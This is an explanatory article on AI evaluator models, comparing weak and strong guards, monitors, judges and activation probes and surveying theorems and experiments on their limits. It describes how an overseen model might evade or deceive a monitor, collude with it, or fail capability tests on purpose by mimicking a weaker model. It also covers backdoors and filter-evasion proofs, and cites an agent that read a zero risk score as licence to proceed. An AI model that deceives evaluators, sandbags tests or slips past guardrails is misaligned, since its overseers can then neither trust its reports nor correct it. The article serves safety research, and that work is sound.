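# Weak and strong evaluator models: capacity, faithfulness and coverage of harms

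## What an evaluator model does, and why some want it to be weaker

An evaluator model is an AI model that scores, flags or blocks the behaviour of another AI model, the overseen model. The overseen model may be a chatbot, or an agent that carries out tasks by operating software such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers rely on evaluators because overseen models write more text and take more actions than people can check. Some evaluators work during training, where their scores shape how the overseen model learns to behave, and others work in daily use, where they can block a reply before the user sees it.

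Researchers disagree about how capable an evaluator should be. Some want it small, simple and closely tied to its written rules, so that people can check it and it has little power to cause trouble itself. Others want it as capable as possible, because a weak evaluator will fail to recognise some harms, and the model it oversees may find ways around it if that model is more capable. Both views depend on claims about how neural networks behave, and much of the dispute is about whether those claims are true.

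### The kinds of evaluator

A reward model takes in a request and a candidate reply, or a record of what an agent did, and returns a number. Developers often build one by training a neural network to predict how a human would rate the behaviour, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues explain in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Training then adjusts the overseen model so that it does more of what scores well, but the score doesn't block any behaviour. A mistake in the reward model can therefore become a habit of the overseen model that persists after the reward model is no longer in use.

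A guard model is a classifier trained to sort prompts, replies or actions into safe and unsafe, often with a label for the type of harm. It is one kind of guardrail, a broader term that also covers a few lines of ordinary code, such as a fixed list of web addresses that the agent may visit. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, distinguishes input guardrails, which inspect what reaches the agent, including the user's message, tool results and memory, from output guardrails, which inspect what leaves it, such as a reply or a command to an outside system. When a guardrail judges an item unsafe, the system usually blocks it or removes the offending part.

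A general-purpose model can do similar work without special training when a developer uses it as a judge. The developer gives it a transcript and a written standard, and asks for a grade, a choice between two replies, or a verdict with reasons. The developer can use the same grade to decide a test result, to reward a model in training, or to block a reply.

A monitor reads an agent's actions during a task, the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts), or both, and returns a flag or a suspicion score. A flag may pause the agent, prompt a human review or just be recorded in a log. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already run monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A monitor with access to the chain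 of thought can look for signs of intent to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, recommends this method but notes that it misses some misbehaviour.

An activation probe reads no text. As the overseen model runs, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, its activations, and the probe turns one of these lists into a probability. The simplest probe computes

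σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The overseen model has already computed h, so the probe adds very little work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's Gemini models, cites research in which probes picked up high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text. A probe's alarm can block an exchange or send it on to a costlier check.

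A verdict of "safe" can also affect what an agent does. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal over the restoration of a video. The agent planned to file a dispute and consulted a risk predictor, which returned a score of 0.0 and an instruction to come up with a safer next action. The agent took the zero as confirmation that it had met every condition, and filed the dispute as planned. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often agents treat a low risk score as permission.

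### Capacity, coverage and two senses of faithfulness

A model's capacity is the number of distinctions it can represent and compute with. Its parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the network, is only a rough measure of capacity, because two networks of the same size can differ greatly in what they have learned to distinguish.

Coverage is the share and range of real harms that an evaluator catches. Recall measures the share, as the fraction of harmful cases that the evaluator flags. The false positive rate is the fraction of harmless cases that it flags. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask developers to publish the proportion of harmful behaviours that evade the monitor, which is 1 minus recall.

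Harm is usually rare, so the false positive rate matters more than it first seems to. Suppose two evaluators review the same 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 80 | 95 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
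| Share of alarms that are real | about 7.4% | about 0.9% |

B catches 15 more harms than A but raises about 9,000 more false alarms, or 600 for each extra harm. If a reviewer spends one minute on every alarm, A creates 18 hours of work and B creates 168. B is the better choice where missing a harm is worse than raising 600 false alarms, which may well be true for help with a biological weapon but probably isn't for a rude reply. If the evaluator blocks exchanges without human review, users lose about 10,000 legitimate exchanges under B.

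Most evaluators return a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both the share of harm caught and the false positive rate. A and B could therefore be the same model with different thresholds, so their rates don't show that B is the stronger evaluator. Here, an evaluator is stronger if it catches more harm at the same false positive rate.

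Recall also doesn't show which types of harm an evaluator misses. A's 20 misses might be a random fifth of everything harmful, or they might be all the cases of one type, such as slow manipulation over a long conversation. Recall is 80% either way, but in the second case A misses an entire type of harm, and anyone who discovers the gap can exploit it repeatedly.

Faithfulness has two meanings in this field. Enforcement faithfulness is how closely the rule an evaluator applies matches the rule somebody wrote. If the written rule is "flag any reply that tells a user to stop taking prescribed medicine", an evaluator that flags every reply that names a medicine is enforcing a much broader rule. Explanation faithfulness is how accurately a model's stated reasons describe what produced its verdict. If the same evaluator flags a harmless note about dosage and reports that the note told the user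 to stop treatment, its explanation is also unfaithful. Davies and Bearman use the word in this second sense when they ask whether a chain of thought matches the computation the model performed. They are discussing the overseen model's reasoning, but the same question applies to an evaluator's stated reasons.

An evaluator can enforce a written rule well but explain its verdicts inaccurately, or the reverse. A keyword filter that prints the word it matched gives the exact reason for its verdict, but it may enforce the rule very poorly. A large model might apply the rule as its author meant it and then give a reason that played no part in the verdict.

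### Smaller, less capable, narrower, more interpretable

People who ask for a "weaker" evaluator may mean one that is smaller (has fewer parameters), less capable (does worse at the tasks in question), narrower (handles a limited range of subjects or decisions), or more interpretable (lets a person trace how it reached a verdict). People often mention these properties together, but in practice a model can easily have one without the others.

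An evaluator's parameter count alone does not show how much it can work out, because a small model can spend longer on a problem. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* describes replacing a model that reasons briefly with an equally capable smaller one that reasons for longer, which takes more total computation. It also found that a weak monitor of a strong agent did better when it had more computing time for each case.

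A narrow evaluator can also be highly capable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers narrow systems that exceed all humans in one domain and lack expert knowledge elsewhere. An evaluator for chemical weapons might be such a system, better than any general model on its own subject but useless on fraud.

A small evaluator is not always interpretable, though interpretability is the property people most readily assume comes with small size. A linear probe is tiny, but its weights apply to activations inside a much larger network, whose features often overlap (this is called superposition), so a reader may learn little from the full list of weights about what the probe responds to. Developers can also pursue interpretability in a very capable system by making it state the claims its answer depends on, as in Bengio's proposal, described below.

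### The case for a weaker evaluator

The argument for a weaker evaluator with the highest stakes is that one as capable as the overseen model could, in principle, develop goals of its own, deceive its developers or side with the model it is supposed to check. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that if a filter is as powerful as the model behind it, someone then has to align the filter. They are sceptical of outside filters in general and do not recommend weak ones, but their point also applies to evaluators. The failures that Davies and Bearman collected from research on chains of thought include collusion between the monitor and the overseen model, but also a monitor that is too weak.

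*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives a reason to think a weak evaluator might be safer. It argues that an agent is made dangerous by the combination of intelligence, goals, and affordances (means of acting on the world), and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. A weak evaluator has less intelligence. If it knows nothing about hacking or persuasion, it cannot escape human control unaided, although the paper warns that several narrow systems with goals might combine their skills. This case for weakness assumes that scheming requires more advanced abilities than judging does, so that a developer can leave out the abilities needed for scheming and keep those needed for judging.

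Sean Sweeney, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed an arrangement that depends on this gap. A powerful AI generates several plans for a user's goal, such as making a lot of money. A weak AI, which need not understand the purpose, compares each plan with a list of "conscience breaches" such as stealing and lying. It estimates quantities like the pain or the risk involved, and fixed formulas convert these into a total weight for the plan. The powerful AI then receives a go or a no-go. A critic in the discussion called the weak component a "plan-classifier" and agreed that it would have no values, only an output that tracks some property of the plan. The critic doubted that it could handle the list, because judging whether a step in the plan directly kills someone is fairly simple, but judging whether the plan fails to hold a person accountable for a wrong is much harder, and other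 items require a forecast of the plan's effects on the whole world. Sweeney had not yet written the formulas, and the proposal depends on the open question of whether anyone can break ethics down into questions that a weak model answers reliably.

A second reason to want a weaker evaluator is that a smaller network has fewer parts, so researchers should be able to examine a larger share of it before they trust it. This assumes that a network with fewer parts is easier to understand, which might not be true if a small network packs more meanings into each part.

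Supporters of weak evaluators also expect them to stick to the written rule. A capable model may use its background knowledge to reinterpret an instruction, and supporters think a simple model is less likely to do so. The clearest version of this approach uses no neural networks at all. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for symbolic guardrails, which are checks carried out by ordinary program code, because language models are probabilistic and can never guarantee that an agent will obey a given requirement. Code can guarantee this for the requirements it encodes, though the paper leaves open whether existing symbolic guardrails cover the requirements that businesses actually have. A small neural classifier cannot give the same guarantee, because it is also probabilistic. Supporters of such a classifier have to assume that its limited capacity keeps it close to the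 written rule, when it could just as well lead the classifier to apply a cruder one.

The least controversial argument for a weaker evaluator is that it costs less to run. It can check every exchange without delaying the user, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* lists delay and false positives among the things that guardrail designers must keep low. It is uncertain how much developers still save after accounting for the false alarms that people must review and the harms the evaluator misses.

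### The case for a stronger evaluator

Some harms are visible only to a reader who understands the subject. Ball and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a complex business plan to reduce costs and recommends dropping clients with certain characteristics. Every sentence in the plan could look harmless on its own. To flag the plan, an evaluator has to work out who would lose service and why that might be discrimination. The premise is that a substantial share of serious harms resemble this plan more than an open threat, and that the share will grow as AI systems take on harder work.

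The other half of the case is that an overseen model more capable than its evaluator may deceive it by finding wording, or a sequence of innocent-looking steps, that the evaluator approves. This assumes that greater general ability gives the overseen model an advantage in deceiving the evaluator. That is plausible, but the evaluator has advantages too. It may see the overseen model's reasoning, and it only has to recognise a bad action, not devise one.

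OpenAI uses a strong evaluator, a frontier reasoning model among the most capable of its time, to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. The review arrives about 30 minutes later, after the session has ended, so colleagues may have already accepted the code by the time a risk score appears. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company extended a parallel system to all outside use in which Astra, a model from September 2026, operates tools, at a "significant compute cost". At least one company can therefore afford a strong monitor for most of its agents' work. This weakens the argument that strong monitors cost too much, though it could still hold for firms with less money or for checks that must finish before a reply goes out.

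Bengio also supports a strong evaluator, but he distrusts the ones companies have now. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he described current practice as patching AI systems with monitors "that we don't trust". LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is developing his alternative, the Scientist AI. It consists of a world model, which generates theories about the causes of what it observes, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how probable a given statement is.

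As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would receive a safety rule and an agent's proposed action. Rules in ordinary language are ambiguous, so it would generate a range of plausible readings. It would then estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if this probability exceeds a set threshold. Checking the action against every reading makes the guardrail cautious by design, and presumably raises its false positive rate.

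The Scientist AI has no goals, but its designers require it to be a strong evaluator. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* states that the guardrail "must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", so that the agent cannot easily get around it. Bengio publicly made the same demand when he launched LawZero, as TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports. A dangerous agent has intelligence, goals and the means to act. The design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and sharply limits the means to act. Unlike Sweeney's classifier, which would be safe because it can do so little, the Scientist AI would be safe because it has no stake in what happens.

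The premise is that training can produce a highly capable predictor without goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, defend it with a formal argument. Their training data records most sources as claims, in the form "this author wrote X", and leaves the truth of X for the predictor to estimate. Training never rewards the predictor for anything that its answers bring about in the world. A predictor that caused serious harm from behind its own guardrail would have to give many false "safe" verdicts that fit together, and nothing in training selects for such a pattern. The paper proves, under stated assumptions, that

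P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among all those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. C is the factor by which training might increase that fraction. As a made-up example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both R and C are small. A reader who suspects that training favours hidden goals for some indirect reason will dispute that C is small, and the theorem cannot settle that dispute.

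The proof also doesn't cover adversarial queries or uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and an honest predictor can still be wrong. A guardrail without goals could therefore approve a harmful action because it failed to detect the harm, so the design needs a predictor that is capable as well as honest.

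*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* disputes this part of the proposal. Its theorems, which rest on standard cryptographic assumptions and specially constructed models, imply that even a guardrail stronger than the model it oversees can miss some dangerous outputs. It also asks why anyone would keep using an untrusted AI if a trustworthy one of equal ability, needing similar computing power, were available to guard it. Bengio's reply in the Wiblin interview is largely practical. He says that companies are building agents because there is demand for them, and that a prediction of harm is enough to stop a bad action, so the predictor can help guard existing agents while his group works on an agent that follows the same principles. In the short term, the guardrail would be an adapted version of an existing language model, which is not perfectly reliable, as the 2025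 proposal acknowledges. Training a version from scratch at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million at the time of the interview.

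## Why an evaluator cannot judge distinctions it does not perceive

An evaluator model that cannot distinguish two replies must judge them the same way, even when one is harmful and the other isn't. Several mathematical results start from this observation. Others start from the related observation that an evaluator may lack the computing time to find a difference that exists.

### Cells and forced errors

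In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) describes an agent by how its perception divides the possible inputs into cells. Two inputs belong to the same cell if the agent cannot tell them apart. One agent is sharper than another if it draws every distinction the other draws and at least one more. Many pairs of agents cannot be compared this way, because each draws a distinction the other does not.

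Write P(s) for what the agent perceives when it receives input s, and g for any calculation it then performs. The central lemma is that

if P(s) = P(s′), then g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)).

The lemma holds because g receives the same thing both times. An evaluator computes its verdict, suspicion score and stated reasons from what it perceives, so all three are constant within a cell. The lemma assumes that the agent carries no memory from one case to the next, and it treats any random numbers the agent uses as part of the input.

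Mahran gives the example of a judge that marks worked solutions with a rubric covering only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning can be valid or flawed, so there are 20 possible solutions, but the judge sorts them into only 10 cells, one for each answer. Each cell contains a valid and a flawed solution, and a longer rubric doesn't separate them if it still covers only the answer.

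An evaluator of harm will make errors if it can't tell harmful replies from harmless ones. Suppose a guard model can't distinguish between 100 replies about medicines, 30 of which are harmful because they recommend an adult dose for a child. The model detects that a reply states a dose, but not who will take it. Flagging all 100 replies catches the 30 harmful ones but raises 70 false alarms, while passing them all misses all 30. Flagging half at random gives, on average, 15 misses and 35 false alarms. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because all 100 replies have the same score.

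Flagging the whole cell is better than flagging none of it when a miss is more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm. Neither choice enforces the written rule, which requires 30 flags. The same lack of capacity therefore causes over-blocking if the developer is cautious and missed harm if the developer is lenient. A new prompt will help only if it gets the model to register who the dose is for. That may be impossible, because a network with limited capacity drops some features entirely and blurs others through superposition.

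### What a test can show about the overseen model

Developers also use evaluators to find out what an overseen model can do, for instance whether it has a dangerous ability. Mahran proves two theorems about such tests that have opposite implications.

The "emulation from above" theorem applies when the overseen model draws every distinction that the evaluator draws. Each of the model's cells then lies inside one of the evaluator's cells, so the model can work out what the evaluator would perceive and answer on that basis. The model can copy any agent that perceives only what the evaluator perceives, and every test will accept the model exactly where it would accept that agent. The model can also pass any test the evaluator can grade, if every question has at least one acceptable answer. The theorem proves only that a suitable way of answering exists. A real model may be unable to compute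 it, may not know how the evaluator perceives things, or may have no tendency to hide anything.

"Detection from below" applies when the overseen model cannot distinguish two inputs that have no acceptable answer in common. The model gives both the same answer, so it fails at least one of them if the evaluator tests both. In the example of the worked solutions, a model that misreads 8 as 3 will fail on one of those two digits. Guessing at random raises the model's chance of passing both to at most 1/4. If the evaluator tests each input m times, the chance of passing every time is at most (1/4)^m.

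A pass therefore shows that the overseen model draws at least the distinctions the test required, but a failure shows much less because the model may have failed on purpose. If it copies a weaker model exactly, its behaviour contains no trace of the concealment for even a much sharper evaluator to find. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model cooperated.

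This can also mislead a developer who treats failure as a sign of concealment. If the developer could test every input, this approach would flag every model that honestly falls short of the evaluator, but never a more discerning model that successfully poses as the evaluator's equal. In practice nobody can test every input, so even honest weaknesses may go unnoticed. Mahran does not estimate how many tests it would take to find one.

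### When a second evaluator helps

Adding an evaluator increases what a group can tell apart if, and only if, the newcomer separates at least one pair of inputs that no existing member separates. Suppose a second guard model registers whether a reply mentions a child, and so splits the cell of 100 medical replies:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a child | 25 | 10 |
| Doesn't mention a child | 5 | 60 |

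Flagging only the replies that mention a child leaves 5 misses and 10 false alarms, which is far better than either earlier choice. The new evaluator doesn't have to be more capable overall, and may be a tiny classifier that is useless for everything else.

If ten copies of the original guard model voted on the same 30 harmful and 70 harmless replies, the vote might average out random errors, but it wouldn't let them draw any distinction that one copy can't. Different models can also share blind spots. Mahran cites research in which the mistakes of leading models became more alike as the models improved, so a panel of different strong models may be less varied than it looks.

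A related theorem covers an evaluator with several sources of information, one of which the overseen model controls, such as its chain of thought. If the evaluator checks the sources against one another and the others stay accurate, the model can use its source to hide only what all the others miss. A log that the model cannot edit can therefore add a useful check, but another explanation from the same model adds no independent evidence.

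### Filters that compute less than the model they guard

Mahran's theory leaves out computing effort. An evaluator could have all the information it needs and still lack the time to work out what it means. Ball and colleagues study this problem for external filters that screen a model's prompts or outputs.

Their main theorem concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the untrusted model and, in use, lack full access to its architecture and weights. The filter's developer can query the model during training. The theorem assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles which take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut. Under this assumption, for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

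In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the model runs for t steps and the filter runs for t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With ε = 1/2, a model that takes a trillion steps would have a filter that takes a million. The theorem applies only if the filter uses less compute than the model, which is usually the case in practice.

Other theorems in the paper cover slower filters but assume the attacker has more help. If the model shares a secret key with malicious users, or has a public key that they can use, no filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical algorithm, can pick out their prompts. Letting the filter reword prompts doesn't solve the problem if it can make only edits that a hidden watermark would survive.

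The theorem on output filters shows that a harmless model can have a harmful counterpart, about equally fast, whose outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the harmless model's. This holds even for filters that compute more than the model. The theorem depends on a strong assumption, that neither the filter nor the model can consult the standard that decides what is harmful. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that the problem would disappear if a filter could compute harmfulness, and that the attacker in this theorem can change the standard of harm along with the model.

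Villa and colleagues dispute how much the output theorem shows. They prove that if a filter reliably enforces one requirement and a model reliably meets another, even under attack, then the two together satisfy both. However, their filter is about as complex as the model, and they suspect that this may be unavoidable, so the result is of little help to anyone who wants a guarantee from a much simpler filter.

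Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. They mean that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, so the model itself must be able to recognise harm. Their theorems support the narrower claim that no efficient outside filter can guarantee safety for every possible model. The theorems don't prove that outside filters fail on the models people build, or that a model's own judgement would be more reliable.

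### How much harm a limited filter leaves

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, start from the fact that safety training usually makes harmful replies less likely but not impossible. They add a filter that may query the model at most q times per prompt before selecting a reply. Their proposition is that, for any fixed q, the rate of harmful replies stays above some positive number c. For a filter that uses statistical queries, they give a lower limit proportional to d/m, where d measures how complex the category of harm is and m is the number of queries.

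The paper only sketches the proofs, and the proposition needs an unstated condition, that the filter has to return one of the model's replies. Otherwise, the filter could refuse every request and release no harm. The limit d/m shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows, so it doesn't imply a permanent floor.

In the experiments, improvement slowed as the number of queries grew. One filter sampled several replies and chose the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. For LLaMA-3.2 3B, a small open model, the harmful rate fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16, and then only to 26% with 64. For the much larger Nemotron-3-Super 120B, the rates were 24%, 12% and 9% at the same query counts.

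These figures probably reflect the filter and the prompts more than any mathematical limit. If each of the small model's 16 replies had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful for about one prompt in a million, and a perfect filter would find a safe reply for every other prompt. The remaining 28% must come from prompts to which the model nearly always gives a harmful reply, or from harms the filter doesn't recognise. The experimenters also used keywords to decide which replies counted as harmful, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so their results don't show how much harm a good classifier would leave.

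### Judges weaker than the model they score

Evaluators also estimate how often a new model behaves well. An evaluator model's verdicts are cheap but biased, so developers can collect a small number of trusted labels, often from human experts, to measure the bias and subtract it. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) works out how many trusted labels this correction can save.

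Let b be the fraction of the new model's replies that are truly acceptable, and let a be the fraction of replies on which the judge agrees with the trusted labels. If

0.5 ≤ a ≤ b,

then no unbiased method can cut the number of trusted labels by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The judge can multiply the value of each trusted label by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), and under this condition ρ² is never more than 1/2. The condition a ≤ b is a way of saying that the judge is no better than the model, and it makes sense when judging a task is about as hard as doing it.

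Suppose a model gives 900 acceptable replies and 100 unacceptable ones. The judge flags all 100 unacceptable replies and 100 acceptable ones, so a and b are both 90%. Despite the judge's perfect recall, ρ² is about 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8, so a developer who would have needed 1,000 trusted labels without the judge still needs about 560. The saving is small because the judge makes as many errors as there are failures to count. Agreement is also a poor guide to a judge's value, since a judge that approved every reply would agree with the truth 90% of the time and save no labels.

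Without the correction, a weak judge can rank models in the wrong order. If several yes-or-no classifiers are right wherever the judge is right, and also in some cases where it is wrong, the judge counts those extra correct answers as errors. It therefore ranks the best classifier last, because that classifier disagrees with it most often.

Dorner and colleagues then measured the possible savings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies. The multiplier was usually below 2, often well below. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the multiplier somewhat, but not above 2 for models better than the judge.

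The theorem limits how well a weak judge can help measure a model's average behaviour, but not how many individual harms the judge can block. It also stops applying when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when developers have plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. Supporters of small evaluators can reasonably argue that the first exception covers some harms, because recognising a threat is easier than carrying it out.

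### How close ordinary evaluators come to the limits

An evaluator may also do much worse than the theorems allow. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured this with a simulated assistant that serves several customers. The assistant states a personal detail, and a monitor must decide whether the detail belongs to the customer who asked or has leaked from another customer's records. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean cases passed. For any monitor that sees a single transcript,

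balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2,

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if leaks and clean cases look statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. Inside the cell of 100 medical replies, TV is 0 as far as the guard model can perceive, and its balanced accuracy is 50% whatever it does.

When TV was 1, the leaked detail was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak without a false alarm. Nine language models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged only 60.9% accuracy. More capable models did not clearly do better, although nine models are too few to reveal anything but a large effect. Xu added one sentence telling the monitor to check whether the detail was of the right type. Among the seven models tested both ways, average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models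 could evidently perceive the difference but had failed to use it without the hint. All nine are well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may not need it.

The same sentence made no difference when TV was 0, as the theorem requires. More evidence did improve accuracy, which reached 90.0% when Xu reran the request with another customer's data changed and told the monitors to compare the two results. Asking them to imagine the second run left accuracy at 50.4%. Six models that received the customer's true record and a rule for comparing it with the reply all scored 100%. On this task, a weak evaluator with the right evidence outperformed a strong one without it.

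Xu's experiment involved accidental leaks, whereas the theorems on filters cover the worst case, in which an attacker or the model itself tries to defeat the filter. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but reply that security researchers have dismissed contrived weaknesses before. In 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw that had seemed a theoretical edge case in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital money).

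The worst case is therefore most relevant where someone has a strong motive and can make many attempts. NIST, the US standards agency, reports a separate proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt, and recommends that organisations keep monitoring and updating theirs. Only measurement on real cases, not these proofs, can show how often the filter will miss a harm when an ordinary user makes no effort to get round it.

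### Evaluators that read a model's internals

The theorem on prompt filters doesn't cover an evaluator with full access to the model's internals. An activation probe has a little of that access and may separate two inputs to which the model responds identically. Mahran shows that a probe's evidence is also one-sided. Different readings for two inputs mean that the network represents them differently, but the network may also distinguish inputs that give the same reading. A probe can prove that a distinction is absent only if it loses none of the information in the activations it reads, and a probe that reduces thousands of numbers to one probability loses nearly all of it.

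Training further limits what a probe can detect. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) rates probes as powerful for detecting bad behaviour that developers have anticipated, but notes that they need labelled examples and can find only what they were trained to find.

Full access to a network may not be enough either. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a network misbehave on particular inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that, for some tasks, a defender who sees only a network's inputs and outputs can repair a backdoored network no more efficiently than by learning the task from scratch. It cites a similar result by Christiano and colleagues for defenders who can read the whole network. That result relies on obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it.

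*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) separates whether a backdoor detector exists from whether it is fast enough to use. With unlimited time, whether one exists depends on the VC dimension of the class of possible models (roughly, how many cases the class can label in every possible way). The paper's detector takes exponential time, so it is impractical for large models. The paper calls a class of models "efficiently defendable" if a detector can work in polynomial time whenever the attacker's change affects a small enough share of inputs. It remains unknown whether ordinarily trained networks, with no deliberate scrambling, are readable enough for an efficient evaluator to find what matters in them.

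## How superposition blurs the rules an evaluator enforces

An evaluator can detect every concept in a rule and still misapply the rule, because the network's signals for different concepts may interfere with one another. The best-developed account of this problem is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "states a dose" or "is in French". Most of the theory comes from networks small enough to analyse completely, and how well it describes large language models is uncertain.

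### Fitting many features into few dimensions

The activations in one layer of a network are a list of d numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of d dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a fixed direction in that space. When several features are present at once, the layer holds the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

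h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ.

Here m is the number of features, xᵢ is the strength of feature i, and wᵢ is its direction, which for simplicity has length 1. A later part of the network can read feature i by measuring how far h points along wᵢ:

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + (the sum of xⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ) over every other feature j).

The term xᵢ is the true strength of the feature, and the sum in brackets is interference from the others. The size of the interference depends on the overlaps wᵢ · wⱼ. An overlap is 0 when two directions are at right angles, 1 when they coincide and −1 when they are opposite. A space of d dimensions can fit only d directions at right angles to one another, so if a network stores more than d features, some of them must overlap.

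Suppose a guard model's directions for "forbidden content" and "chemistry homework" have an overlap of 0.3. A harmless reply about chemistry homework then produces a reading of 0.3 for forbidden content. If the overlap is −0.3, forbidden content presented as chemistry homework produces a reading of 0.7 when it should produce 1. In both cases, the rule the model enforces depends partly on whether the text resembles chemistry homework, although nobody wrote that into the rule.

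Overlap does little damage when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because an absent feature adds nothing to the sum. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was present in every input, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

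The network could do this because its last step replaced negative numbers with zero, which removed negative interference. A small negative offset before that step also removed weak positive interference, though it reduced true signals by the same amount.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value indicates the first and a negative value the second. The reading is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel to zero, which is also the value when neither is present. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, both occur together in 1 input in 10,000. The total expected error is then 0.0002, compared with 0.01 if the network stored one feature perfectly and ignored the other.

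Sharing is 50 times better on average, but all its errors fall on one combination, and many rules are about combinations. Suppose "states an adult dose" and "is addressed to a child" share a number in this way. A reply that recommends an adult dose for a child then produces the same number as a reply that has neither feature. The two replies are therefore in the same cell, in Mahran's sense, and no later calculation can separate them.

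### Which features get a clean direction

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out which features a network should store cleanly if it is to make the smallest average error. They define the capacity of a single feature as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / (the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all features j, including i itself).

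Here the directions can have any length. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature the network doesn't store has a capacity of 0. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2, and each in a regular pentagon has 2/5. The capacities of all the features add up to at most d, so in a network with 100 dimensions they total at most 100.

Training reduces the loss, which is the network's average error on its training examples. When capacity is divided in the best way, giving a little more to any feature that shares its dimensions would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a whole dimension to itself if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this amount. It gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, sharing is optimal only if the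 features are sparse enough. Otherwise each feature gets a whole dimension or none. Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes in trained networks, with sharp transitions between them.

An evaluator's training loss does not reflect how much damage a missed harm would do unless developers build that in. Elhage and colleagues used a loss in which dropping a feature adds a penalty of roughly its importance weight multiplied by how often it appears. A feature found in 1 training example in 100,000 therefore needs 1,000 times the weight of a feature found in 1 in 100 to count equally. An evaluator trained without such weights would tend to represent common problems such as insults cleanly, but pack together or drop the signs of rare ones, such as a particular step in culturing a pathogen. This is an inference from toy models, and nobody has established it by measuring the features of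 a guard model.

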